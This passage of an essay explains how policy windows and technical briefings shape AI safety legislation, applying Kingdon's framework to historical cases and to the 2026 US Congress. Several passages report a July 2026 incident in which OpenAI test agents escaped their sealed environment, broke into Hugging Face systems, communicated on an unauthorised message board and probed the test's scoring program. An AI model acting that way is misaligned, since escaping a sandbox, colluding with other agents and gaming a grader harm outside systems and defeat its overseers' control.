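# Policy windows for AI safety: how technical briefings inform lawmakers and regulators

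## How lawmakers get technical advice on AI

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption because attention, a workable proposal and political will coincide. Outside such periods, most bills fail, however good the case for them. Bills on AI safety, which aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, are even harder to pass because few legislators have any technical training. They learn about the technology from company lobbyists, university researchers, campaigners or their own aides. Much of this happens in briefings, which are meetings to inform officials or their staff, usually in private, without sworn testimony or an official record.

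### What the advice is about

Most of the safety debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the US government kept under export controls until about the end of June 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This definition is hard to write into law because a model at the frontier this year will soon look ordinary, and a statute needs something that people can measure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, places its publication duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier-model developers with over $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*.

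Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, when the agent escaped its sealed test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, Lau and colleagues write, OpenAI announced that it was responsible and that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. The agent went where its operators had not meant it to go, but it is less clear whether they had lost the ability to stop it, because they may only have noticed late. Officials were already talking about loss of control before this incident. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on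 the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, telling the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

Independent evaluation is testing of a model, or of a developer's safety practices, by a body other than the developer. Without it, lawmakers have to rely on the company that sells a model to tell them whether it is dangerous. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring the companies it covers to arrange yearly third-party audits of their frontier models (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

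### The channels

Advice can reach a legislature in several ways, which differ in who hears it, whether anyone can read it afterwards and whether the speaker is under oath.

| Channel | Who attends | On the record? | Sworn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | A legislator, often with an aide, and one or more advisers | No | No |
| Staff meeting | Aides and advisers, without the legislator | No | No |
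| Roundtable | Several officials and several experts in one discussion | The organiser decides | Normally no |
| Hearing | Committee members and invited witnesses, with press and public unless the committee closes it | Yes, usually with a published transcript | Sometimes, at the committee's discretion |
| Classified briefing | Legislators, aides with security clearance, and officials or experts with access to the secrets | No public record | Normally no |
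| Written submission | Nobody meets; an expert sends a paper to a committee | Usually, if the committee publishes it | Normally no |
| Comments on a draft | The drafters and whoever receives the text, mostly in writing | Public in most rulemaking, often private for bills | No |

Hearings involve far more procedure than the other ways lawmakers get technical advice. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes four types. Committees hold legislative hearings to learn about the subject of a bill, oversight hearings to check how the executive branch is carrying out policy, investigative hearings to look into alleged wrongdoing, and, in the Senate, confirmation hearings to consider the president's nominees. Witnesses at investigative hearings are more likely to appear under subpoena (a legal order to attend) and under oath. Technical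 researchers are most likely to testify at legislative hearings, where most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath.

House witnesses generally file written testimony in advance, often by 24 to 48 hours, and give only a brief spoken summary before the questions start, according to Davis (2008), in *House Committee Hearings*. Anything that takes longer than a few minutes to explain therefore has to go in the written testimony. Most hearings are open, but a committee can vote to close one to the press and public for a reason that the chamber's rules allow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*.

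Private briefings are much less formal, and lawmakers can ask questions that few would probably ask on camera. García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, met more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and offered them a 45-minute briefing, usually led by two people from her team. She held eight more meetings with staff alone. She found that both legislators and aides welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

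The privacy that makes meetings with lawmakers useful also hides them from the public. The Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns on AI and children, claims in *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) that its experts advised bill authors and testified in more than 25 states in half a year. Voters can usually find the testimony, but the advice, which may well have done more to shape the bills, leaves no public record unless someone mentions it.

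Who can comment on a draft policy depends on who gets to see it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long proposal for federal AI law as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for reactions before they introduce a bill. Anyone could read it and object. By late July, the White House had reportedly shared its draft safety standards for new models with the leading AI companies for feedback, but Lau and colleagues could find no public version at the end of the month. Without one, independent researchers could not check the standards for mistakes.

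Classified briefings also exclude most researchers, but for a better reason: some evidence about weapons or cyberattacks is dangerous to publish. However, legislators who hear that evidence can't easily ask an outside expert for a second opinion.

Members of Congress also organise their own advice. In November 2026 a cross-party group in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find the cause and inform Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

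### From draft to law

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. The committee may hold a hearing on the bill but seldom has to. It can also hold a hearing before any bill exists, so that members can use what they learn to write one. The next step is the markup, a session in which committee members propose changes to the text and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. If they approve it, the bill must still be scheduled for the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes on it. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president for signature.

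The Obernolte and Trahan draft shows how slow this can be even for a proposal with sponsors in both parties. It ran to 269 pages and covered subjects from classroom curricula to safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing. By November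 Trahan was rewriting it, according to press reports that Lau and colleagues cite. The delay has an upside for advisers, because a bill's wording stays open to change long after it is introduced.

A bill can need several floor votes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that covers data centres' energy costs, among other things, but senators still had to consider amendments before voting on final passage.

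A regulatory agency can make rules only within the powers a law has given it, but it needs no further vote of the legislature to use them. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, and then issues a final rule with its reasons and its answers to significant objections. Legislators don't have to explain how they respond to a briefing. Agencies sometimes move faster by issuing an interim rule, which can take effect before the usual round of comments. The Commerce Department issued one on 16 November 2026 to deal with a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

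### How much lawmakers know

The number of AI bills in state legislatures would strain even lawmakers with technical training. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that speaks for startups, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states in this year's sessions. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* gives a lower total, 1,346, but across 48 states. Four states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which would leave 46, so Transformer's total may include special sessions. MultiState, which tracks bills for clients, counted 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025.

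These totals are rough, in part because MultiState's definition of an AI bill covers facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, study committees and budget items for AI education. Even counts of new laws differ, with Brennen finding 109 in 29 states by 1 July 2026 and the Transparency Coalition finding 84 in 27. The rise since 2024 is large enough to be clear despite these differences. Jones (2026), writing for a trade association of technology companies, reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state with a session this year took up AI. But very little of this activity concerns the most powerful systems. Brennen reports that only a handful of states introduced bills this year resembling the frontier-model laws of California and New York, while more than 100 bills addressed companion chatbots.

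UK lawmakers have small offices. García Martínez reports that an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. She judged that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, which mostly meant occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their aides knew slightly more, though one told her that ChatGPT was only good for recipes.

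This is one campaigner's impression of her own meetings, and a campaigner who offers briefings has some incentive to conclude that people need them. But she began by seeking out parliamentarians interested in AI, and the others she met had at least agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject, so those who never replied probably know less.

There is less evidence about Congress, but it suggests the same pattern. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no other instructions. His organisation trains such staff, so he too has an interest in the claim that they lack expertise. Some lawmakers do have a technical background, most obviously Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. But Congress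 abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Outside fellowships supply only some of the missing expertise, and briefings sponsored by AI companies supply much of the rest.

Lawmakers and their staff knowing little about AI probably does more damage in Washington than in London. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, points out in the same article that civil servants do more of the policy work in a parliamentary system, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. The congressional aide drafting a bill may be poorly informed, which is likely to matter more than an MP asking a minister a bad question.

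Better information wouldn't necessarily get more laws passed. Fewer than 15 per cent of state bills become law on average, according to MultiState, and many fail for reasons that a briefing can't change. In November 2026, eight AI bills were waiting in one committee of the Ohio House, with a deadline in mid-December. The chairman, Thad Claggett, said that none was ready for a vote and that badly written rules could do unintended harm. Christine Cockley, who sponsored one of the bills, blamed the delay partly on the technology industry's political influence, according to WOWO's *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*. A good technical adviser could help fix the drafting and get the bills moving if Claggett is right, but would achieve little while he chairs the committee if Cockley is right. We therefore need to ask both when technical advice on AI can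 matter and what makes it matter.

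## What makes a policy window open and close

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of when proposals succeed in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He wanted to know why the federal government suddenly takes up a subject after ignoring it for years. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* (2013), his evidence was more than 240 interviews with people in and around the government, mostly about health and transport. Scholars now call his account the multiple streams framework. Hudson's *Policy Windows* traces the idea of a window to spaceflight, where a launch that misses its slot has to wait for the next suitable alignment.

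### The three streams

Kingdon thought that identifying a problem, working out the options and choosing one could happen in any order. He adapted a 1972 theory of how universities and other large organisations make decisions, and described three processes that run side by side, mostly at different speeds and with different people in charge.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials think need action. Most bad conditions never enter it, because officials have time for only a few. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) points out that a statistic usually attracts attention only when it changes. A rise in unemployment from 6 to 10 per cent is news, for example, while a rate of 10 per cent draws little notice in a country that always has it. Officials also find out about problems when an existing programme fails, or when something goes badly and visibly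 wrong.

The policy stream is the set of proposals ready for use. Researchers, congressional aides, officials and lobbyists pass ideas around for years, dropping or rewriting most of them. Kingdon thought the proposals that survive tend to look technically workable, fit the specialists' values, be affordable, and seem acceptable to the public and elected politicians. He called the slow work of getting people used to an idea "softening", and many private briefings on AI are useful mainly for this.

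The politics stream consists of the national mood, elections and office-holders that permit action. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean what politicians believe the public wants or will tolerate, which can differ from poll results. An election can change this stream overnight, but a workable proposal takes years to develop, so good proposals often exist long before anyone in power wants them.

A policy entrepreneur has to connect the streams. This is a person or group that invests time and reputation in joining a proposal to a problem when a window opens. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) describes the job as framing a problem, having a solution ready, and exploiting whatever motive politicians have to choose it. The solution needs to exist already because attention usually moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis add that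 persistence and access to powerful people make success more likely. An outsider with both still needs support from someone in office, and Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer argue in *Travelling Far and Wide?* (2022) that at least one elected leader, such as the relevant minister, must support the idea and be willing to build a majority for it.

### How windows open and close

Some windows open on a schedule. Elections, annual budgets and the renewal of expiring programmes force politicians to make decisions by a known date, so advisers can plan backwards from it, but so can everyone else. In the United States, lawmakers can also attach proposals to a bill that is already moving, and Cairney and Zahariadis describe a rush to do so whenever a major bill looks likely to pass.

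Disasters and scandals open policy windows without warning, and nobody knows how long the windows will last. Different openings also favour different proposals. Officials responding to a disaster look for something that might fix the problem, while election winners often arrive with favourite policies and look for problems that would justify them.

Writers on the framework disagree about how many of the three streams have to line up. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation based on theories of the policy process* puts the minimum at two and says advocates can create windows as well as wait for them. Herweg and colleagues require all three to be ready, and think that even then change usually needs a window. The difference matters less than it seems, because two streams may be enough to get a subject discussed, but a law needs a text, a reason and a majority.

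Kingdon also listed reasons why windows close, which Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarises. Officials may think they have fixed the problem, or conclude that the effort is making no progress. The crisis may pass, or a key person may leave. Sometimes no single proposal attracts enough support. The first reason is a particular danger for AI safety bills, because a voluntary promise from AI companies can make the problem look solved.

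An Irish health reform shows how quickly conditions can change. An expert group drew up recommendations for better diabetes care, but by the time it had finished, a recession was shrinking health budgets, and the health service had frozen recruitment and set up a new directorate for clinical care. According to *Developing recommendations to improve the quality of diabetes care in Ireland*, the recession and the new directorate both helped close the window for the group's report. But the directorate was organising programmes for individual diseases, which gave campaigners a new window to propose one for diabetes with its own national head.

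### Disasters and long quiet periods

Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event, a sudden event that causes harm or alarm and draws public and official attention to a problem. *After Disaster* (1997) adds that such events are fairly rare and that officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. AI incidents do not always fit this last condition. In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of an intrusion and OpenAI's admission that its agent was responsible.

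Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the amount of damage didn't determine how much Congress did. Earthquakes had a standing community of scientists and engineers who knew what they wanted from the government, while hurricanes had much less of one, and Congress mostly talked about relief. This may be the most useful finding in the literature for technical researchers, because it suggests that an organised group of experts affects how the government responds to a disaster.

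*Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, repeats Kingdon's point that a dramatic event has only a temporary effect unless there is firmer evidence of a problem. For example, several crashes of the same plane model are much harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single crash.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject often stays nearly still for decades and then changes a great deal in a few years, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the quiet periods, a small circle of officials, companies and committee members controls the subject, and the public accepts their description of it. When that description loses credibility, other committees, agencies and courts claim a say. Each new body draws more attention to the subject, which brings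 in others.

Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s, most Americans heard about it as a source of cheap, modern energy, and a friendly congressional committee oversaw it. Press coverage and hearings had turned critical by the early 1970s, years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident hit an industry that had already lost much of its political protection. Starting the story in 1979 would give the accident far too much credit, which is a good reason to be careful with the idea that one AI disaster would transform policy.

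### The 1962 drug amendments

The American drug law of 1962 is the clearest example of a ready proposal meeting a sudden event, and it also shows how loosely the proposal and the event can be related.

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry. He was mainly concerned that companies charged high prices for patented drugs and spent heavily on persuading doctors to prescribe new ones, whether or not they were better than the old. The bill he introduced in 1961 would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs worked. The existing law, from 1938, required only evidence of safety, and a company could start selling a drug after a waiting period unless the agency objected.

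In Kingdon's terms, Kefauver had a worked-out proposal, but few of his colleagues considered the problem urgent. The politics were even less favorable. In June 1962, Kennedy administration officials and aides to hostile senators met without him and agreed on a much weaker bill.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere had taken for sleeplessness or nausea. About 10,000 children were born with severe damage, often to their arms and legs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey had repeatedly delayed the application to sell it because she found the safety evidence too weak. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* told her story on its front page. By most accounts, Kefauver's staff had given the story to the reporter, Morton Mintz.

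Within weeks, the article had made drug regulation a matter of protecting children, which made it politically dangerous to oppose. Kennedy, whose officials had helped to weaken the bill, asked for a stronger one. Both chambers passed it without a vote against, and he signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article appeared.

Parts of the law clearly responded to thalidomide. The manufacturer had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental. The new law tightened control of such trials and generally required participants' consent. It also ended automatic approval, so a company now needed a positive decision from the FDA.

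Other parts of the law had little to do with the disaster. The most important was the requirement to prove that a drug worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old safety rule. The law also regulated drug advertising and required generic names on labels, both of which came from Kefauver's earlier campaign. It left out compulsory patent licensing, the part of his bill that went furthest on prices. The policy window allowed Congress to pass the provisions that most senators could accept, but not the one that the industry hated most.

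*The Pre-Positioning Problem* by gabsherm, the first essay in a series on how advocates could prepare for an AI crisis, describes a similar pattern in laws passed after later crises. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. The 2008 bank rescue grew from a short Treasury proposal. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020.

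These examples support the case for preparation, but less so for outside advocates, because all three proposals came from people already inside government, as gabsherm acknowledges. The examples also include only cases where a law passed. To know how much preparation helps, we would also need to count the proposals that were ready when a crisis came and still failed, which gabsherm has not yet done.

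### Signs that a measure has a chance

Cairney and Zahariadis suggest ways to measure each stream. Together with Kingdon's reasons why windows close, these can form a checklist for judging any AI policy.

| What to check | Encouraging signs | Discouraging signs |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stream | A recognised measure of harm has risen sharply; officials from different parties describe the problem in similar terms | One striking incident with no wider evidence; officials believe a promise or earlier rule has dealt with it |
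| Policy stream | A full legal text exists; specialists agree that the tests it requires are possible; a body has the staff and money to enforce it | Several rival bills with no agreement between them; duties that nobody knows how to measure |
| Politics stream | A sponsor controls the timetable or has the support of someone who does; new office-holders want the measure; opponents are weak or divided | The committee chair is against it; a well-funded group is campaigning to stop it |
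| Timing | A budget, expiry date or other deadline forces a decision | Nobody has to decide by any particular date |

The politics row needs to be adjusted for each country. In Washington, a bill can fail in either chamber or at the president's desk, so all three need separate checks. In the United Kingdom, one party normally controls both the government and the Commons, and Zahariadis has proposed simply looking at where the governing party stands. The European Union spreads power across several institutions, and Cairney and Zahariadis think the framework suits it well.

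Readers can also use the list to identify what people disagree about. In the argument over Ohio's stalled AI bills, the committee chairman placed the obstacle in the policy stream, while the sponsor who blamed the technology industry placed it in the politics stream.

The table can't produce a probability, because nobody has worked out how much each sign should count. It works best when someone fills it in before the vote and keeps the answers, because encouraging signs are too easy to find once a bill has passed.

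### Studies of AI policy

Researchers have applied the framework far more often to other subjects. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) reviewed 334 applications published between 2014 and 2022. Health made up 27 per cent, governance 25 per cent and the environment 13 per cent. Technology was a separate category but not among the six largest. The review's coverage ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so it misses most of the period in which legislators have taken AI seriously.

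*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) is one study that does apply the framework to AI. It examines official AI documents from the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional bloc that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers coded the challenges that these governments wanted AI to solve, such as dependence on oil, as the problem stream. They coded proposed laws and ethics guidelines as the policy stream, and references to leadership and funding as the politics stream. They found that the governments had mostly preferred national strategies and ethical principles to binding rules.

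This is far from a test of policy windows for AI safety. The "problem" in the Gulf documents was mainly how to get the benefits of AI, and top-down government plans replaced much of the competition that Kingdon saw in Washington. Official strategies also show how governments justified their choices, which may differ from why they made them. A study of Congress would need to follow bills that failed as well as those that passed, and to include interviews, as Kingdon's did. For now, the case for applying the framework to AI safety laws rests almost entirely on its record elsewhere.

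### Does the theory explain anything?

Critics have long complained that scholars recognise windows only afterwards. The political scientist Paul Sabatier and others said that scholars seem to invoke windows to save an explanation once they know the result. Mucciaroni argues on logical grounds that if a law passed, some powerful people must have considered its subject a problem and the politics must have permitted it. It is therefore hard to imagine a law that would count against the theory.

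Supporters have replied by making the claims more specific. Cairney and Zahariadis set out five hypotheses, including that politicians are more receptive to a proposal when it fits the national mood and powerful interest groups put up little opposition. Researchers could measure both conditions in advance, so the hypothesis could be proved wrong. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international group of scholars who now work from shared hypotheses. But of 3,459 articles that cited the framework's main texts between 2014 and 2022, fewer than one in ten applied it. An earlier review found that scholars used the same terms but often meant different things by them.

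The critics are right that Kingdon's theory is poor at prediction. In June 1962, nobody using it could have said that Kefauver's bill would become law within four months. But Kefauver would have learned from the theory that the bill was worth keeping ready and, by late July, that he should move fast. Much of the criticism doesn't apply to scheduled windows, such as elections and budget deadlines, because their dates are known in advance.

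The other common objection is that the streams are not independent. Experts shape proposals to suit the politicians whose votes they need, as Mucciaroni points out, and problems create political coalitions. When fuel prices rose in the 1970s, businesses that shipped goods by truck joined liberal consumer groups to demand trucking deregulation. Sometimes the same people work in every stream. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of London in which the mayor helped define the problem of road congestion, promoted the solution and had the power to adopt it.

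Kingdon allowed for some connections between the streams, and his defenders can argue that separating them is a device for analysis. The separation is still useful, since a bill can be written but lack a majority. But the thalidomide case counts against any strong claim that the streams are independent. If Kefauver's staff did give the story to the *Post*, the people who had written the solution also helped to publicise the problem. With AI the overlap is even greater, as the largest developers discover many of the risks, publish much of the evidence, suggest rules and lobby on the bills.

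Another of Mucciaroni's criticisms, which is harder to answer, is that the framework explains when something happens better than why it happens, because it concentrates on conditions that change quickly. Poverty stayed off the American agenda for decades partly because people believed that nothing could be done about it, or that the poor were to blame for it. Beliefs like these, and institutions such as the Senate, determine which proposals ever come close to having a policy window. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that scholars have kept refining Kingdon's model without examining its foundations as carefully.

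### Acting too early, too late or too fast

Even if people could spot windows reliably, they might not know enough to use them well. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

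AI policy raises a similar worry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an international scientific report that calls it an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists the same problem among the costs of badly managed agendas: windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence.

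Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting early, using the history of internet security as an example. The internet's designers built the first networks for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1976 researchers were already describing hundreds of computer crimes and warning that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial they were too deeply built in to remove easily.

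The story is persuasive about the harm of delay, but it only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. People had much of the relevant knowledge by 1976, but officials weren't paying attention, and after 1988 policymakers responded to the individual incident and left the design unchanged. Kingdon's framework explains that failure better than a shortage of evidence does. The example also relies partly on hindsight, because strict security rules in the 1970s might have slowed the internet's growth, and nobody can measure how much would have been lost.

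Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues favour laws that produce evidence, such as duties to publish safety information, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. These measures look sensible under either half of the dilemma, because they help the government find out sooner if the risks are large and only give companies some unnecessary paperwork if the risks are small. They are much less useful if the first serious accident is irreversible, which is the case that worries many AI safety researchers most.

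Another objection is that windows produce bad law because everyone is in a hurry. In 2020, for example, the pandemic closed schools and British governments had only weeks to replace the summer exams. According to *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK*, they saw only two feasible options, which were to use teachers' grades alone or to adjust them with an algorithm. They chose the algorithm, defended it, and abandoned it in August within days of the public outcry. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* describes the episode as two quick, successive decisions that failed to solve the problem. Ministers could reverse course quickly because the decisions were their own and covered one year's grades, but Congress would find it much harder to undo a statute.

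Kefauver's law is a more complicated example. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients, with little benefit in return. Other researchers replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too. The argument is mostly about the requirement to prove that drugs work. Senators had been hearing about that idea since well before the thalidomide story broke, so it was one of the least rushed parts of the law.

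Preparation therefore partly answers the objection about haste, because a proposal that specialists have debated for two years will probably contain fewer mistakes than one written in a weekend. But people who already have a proposal will be tempted to present it as the answer to whatever has just happened, and few legislators have time in a crisis to check whether it is. An adviser can at least say which provisions would have prevented the incident and which are there for other reasons.

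Legislators can protect themselves by giving emergency powers an expiry date, as Congress did with many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act. When those powers came up for renewal, Congress made most of them permanent. The expiry date still gave opponents a scheduled window that they would not otherwise have had, and several years to collect evidence about how the government had used the powers.

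## The window in the US Congress in 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. It had several bills to choose from, warnings from the heads of the largest AI companies, and an incoming Democratic majority that promised to act. Kingdon's critics object that scholars recognise policy windows only afterwards. In this case politicians, lobbyists and reporters said at the time that a window was open or closing, so we can check their claims against what followed.

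### From April to August

The debate picked up in April with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that caused concern because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Around the start of June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call (2026). Days later, on 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft. Under its preemption provision, federal law would displace state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth, director of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

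The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July attributed it to an autonomous agent, but a brief independent investigation found that about 700 agents had joined in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the investigation on 26 August. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the agents in the attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

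The agents cooperated although nobody had told them to, so the incident is stronger evidence of loss of control than OpenAI's first account suggested. But it is weaker evidence about the products companies sell, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, so the incident can't have produced it, but its sponsors used the incident to argue for it. In the press release from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's breakout, and Representative Scott Peters warned that the window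 to get AI policy right "is closing".

The White House preferred to deal with the companies directly. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) described secret work on safety measures in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, along with complaints from lawmakers that the administration's approach was "ad-hoc". Congress was away for much of the summer, including the day METR published its findings. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

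### Three weeks in September

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic after only four months, giving up his shares in the company. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

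Coxon's post contained no new test results, but it seems to have drawn a stronger reaction from Congress than METR's investigation had two weeks earlier. It was short and frightening, it came from an insider who had made a personal sacrifice to say it, and lawmakers were about to return to Washington. The post would have been much easier to dismiss if the July attack had not come first.

The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The essay asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, and said the window was open "for now". Lehane wanted the rules to cover only the handful of well-funded companies building the most capable systems, and said OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look cooperative, since its agents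 had attacked Hugging Face. Still, opponents of regulation could no longer claim that the whole industry was against it.

Most of the hope rested on talks among three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted Cruz and Klobuchar confirming that they were working on it. Her unnamed sources called it the only viable option before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it the following week, but they did not. By 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, was reporting disputes over how far the bill should go.

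Outside Congress, alarm about AI was still growing. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax".

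Senate Republicans' views were more mixed than their president's. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted Thune calling the bill the "right approach", though he doubted it would get any traction. John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their party's policy lunch that day.

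On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the election as "essentially shut", one week after Lehane had called it open. Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a briefing by outside experts for the same day. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask that day for unanimous consent to pass a narrower bill, a request that a single objection can block. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterwards too.

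The Senate talks have ended, at least for the autumn. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on the bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, when the old Congress meets between the election and the start of the new Congress.

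That same day Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. It relies largely on internal and external auditors. On 3 December each company agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. This is close to one of the reasons Kingdon gives for windows closing, because a senator who wanted to avoid the subject could now say that somebody was dealing with it.

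### What the bills would do

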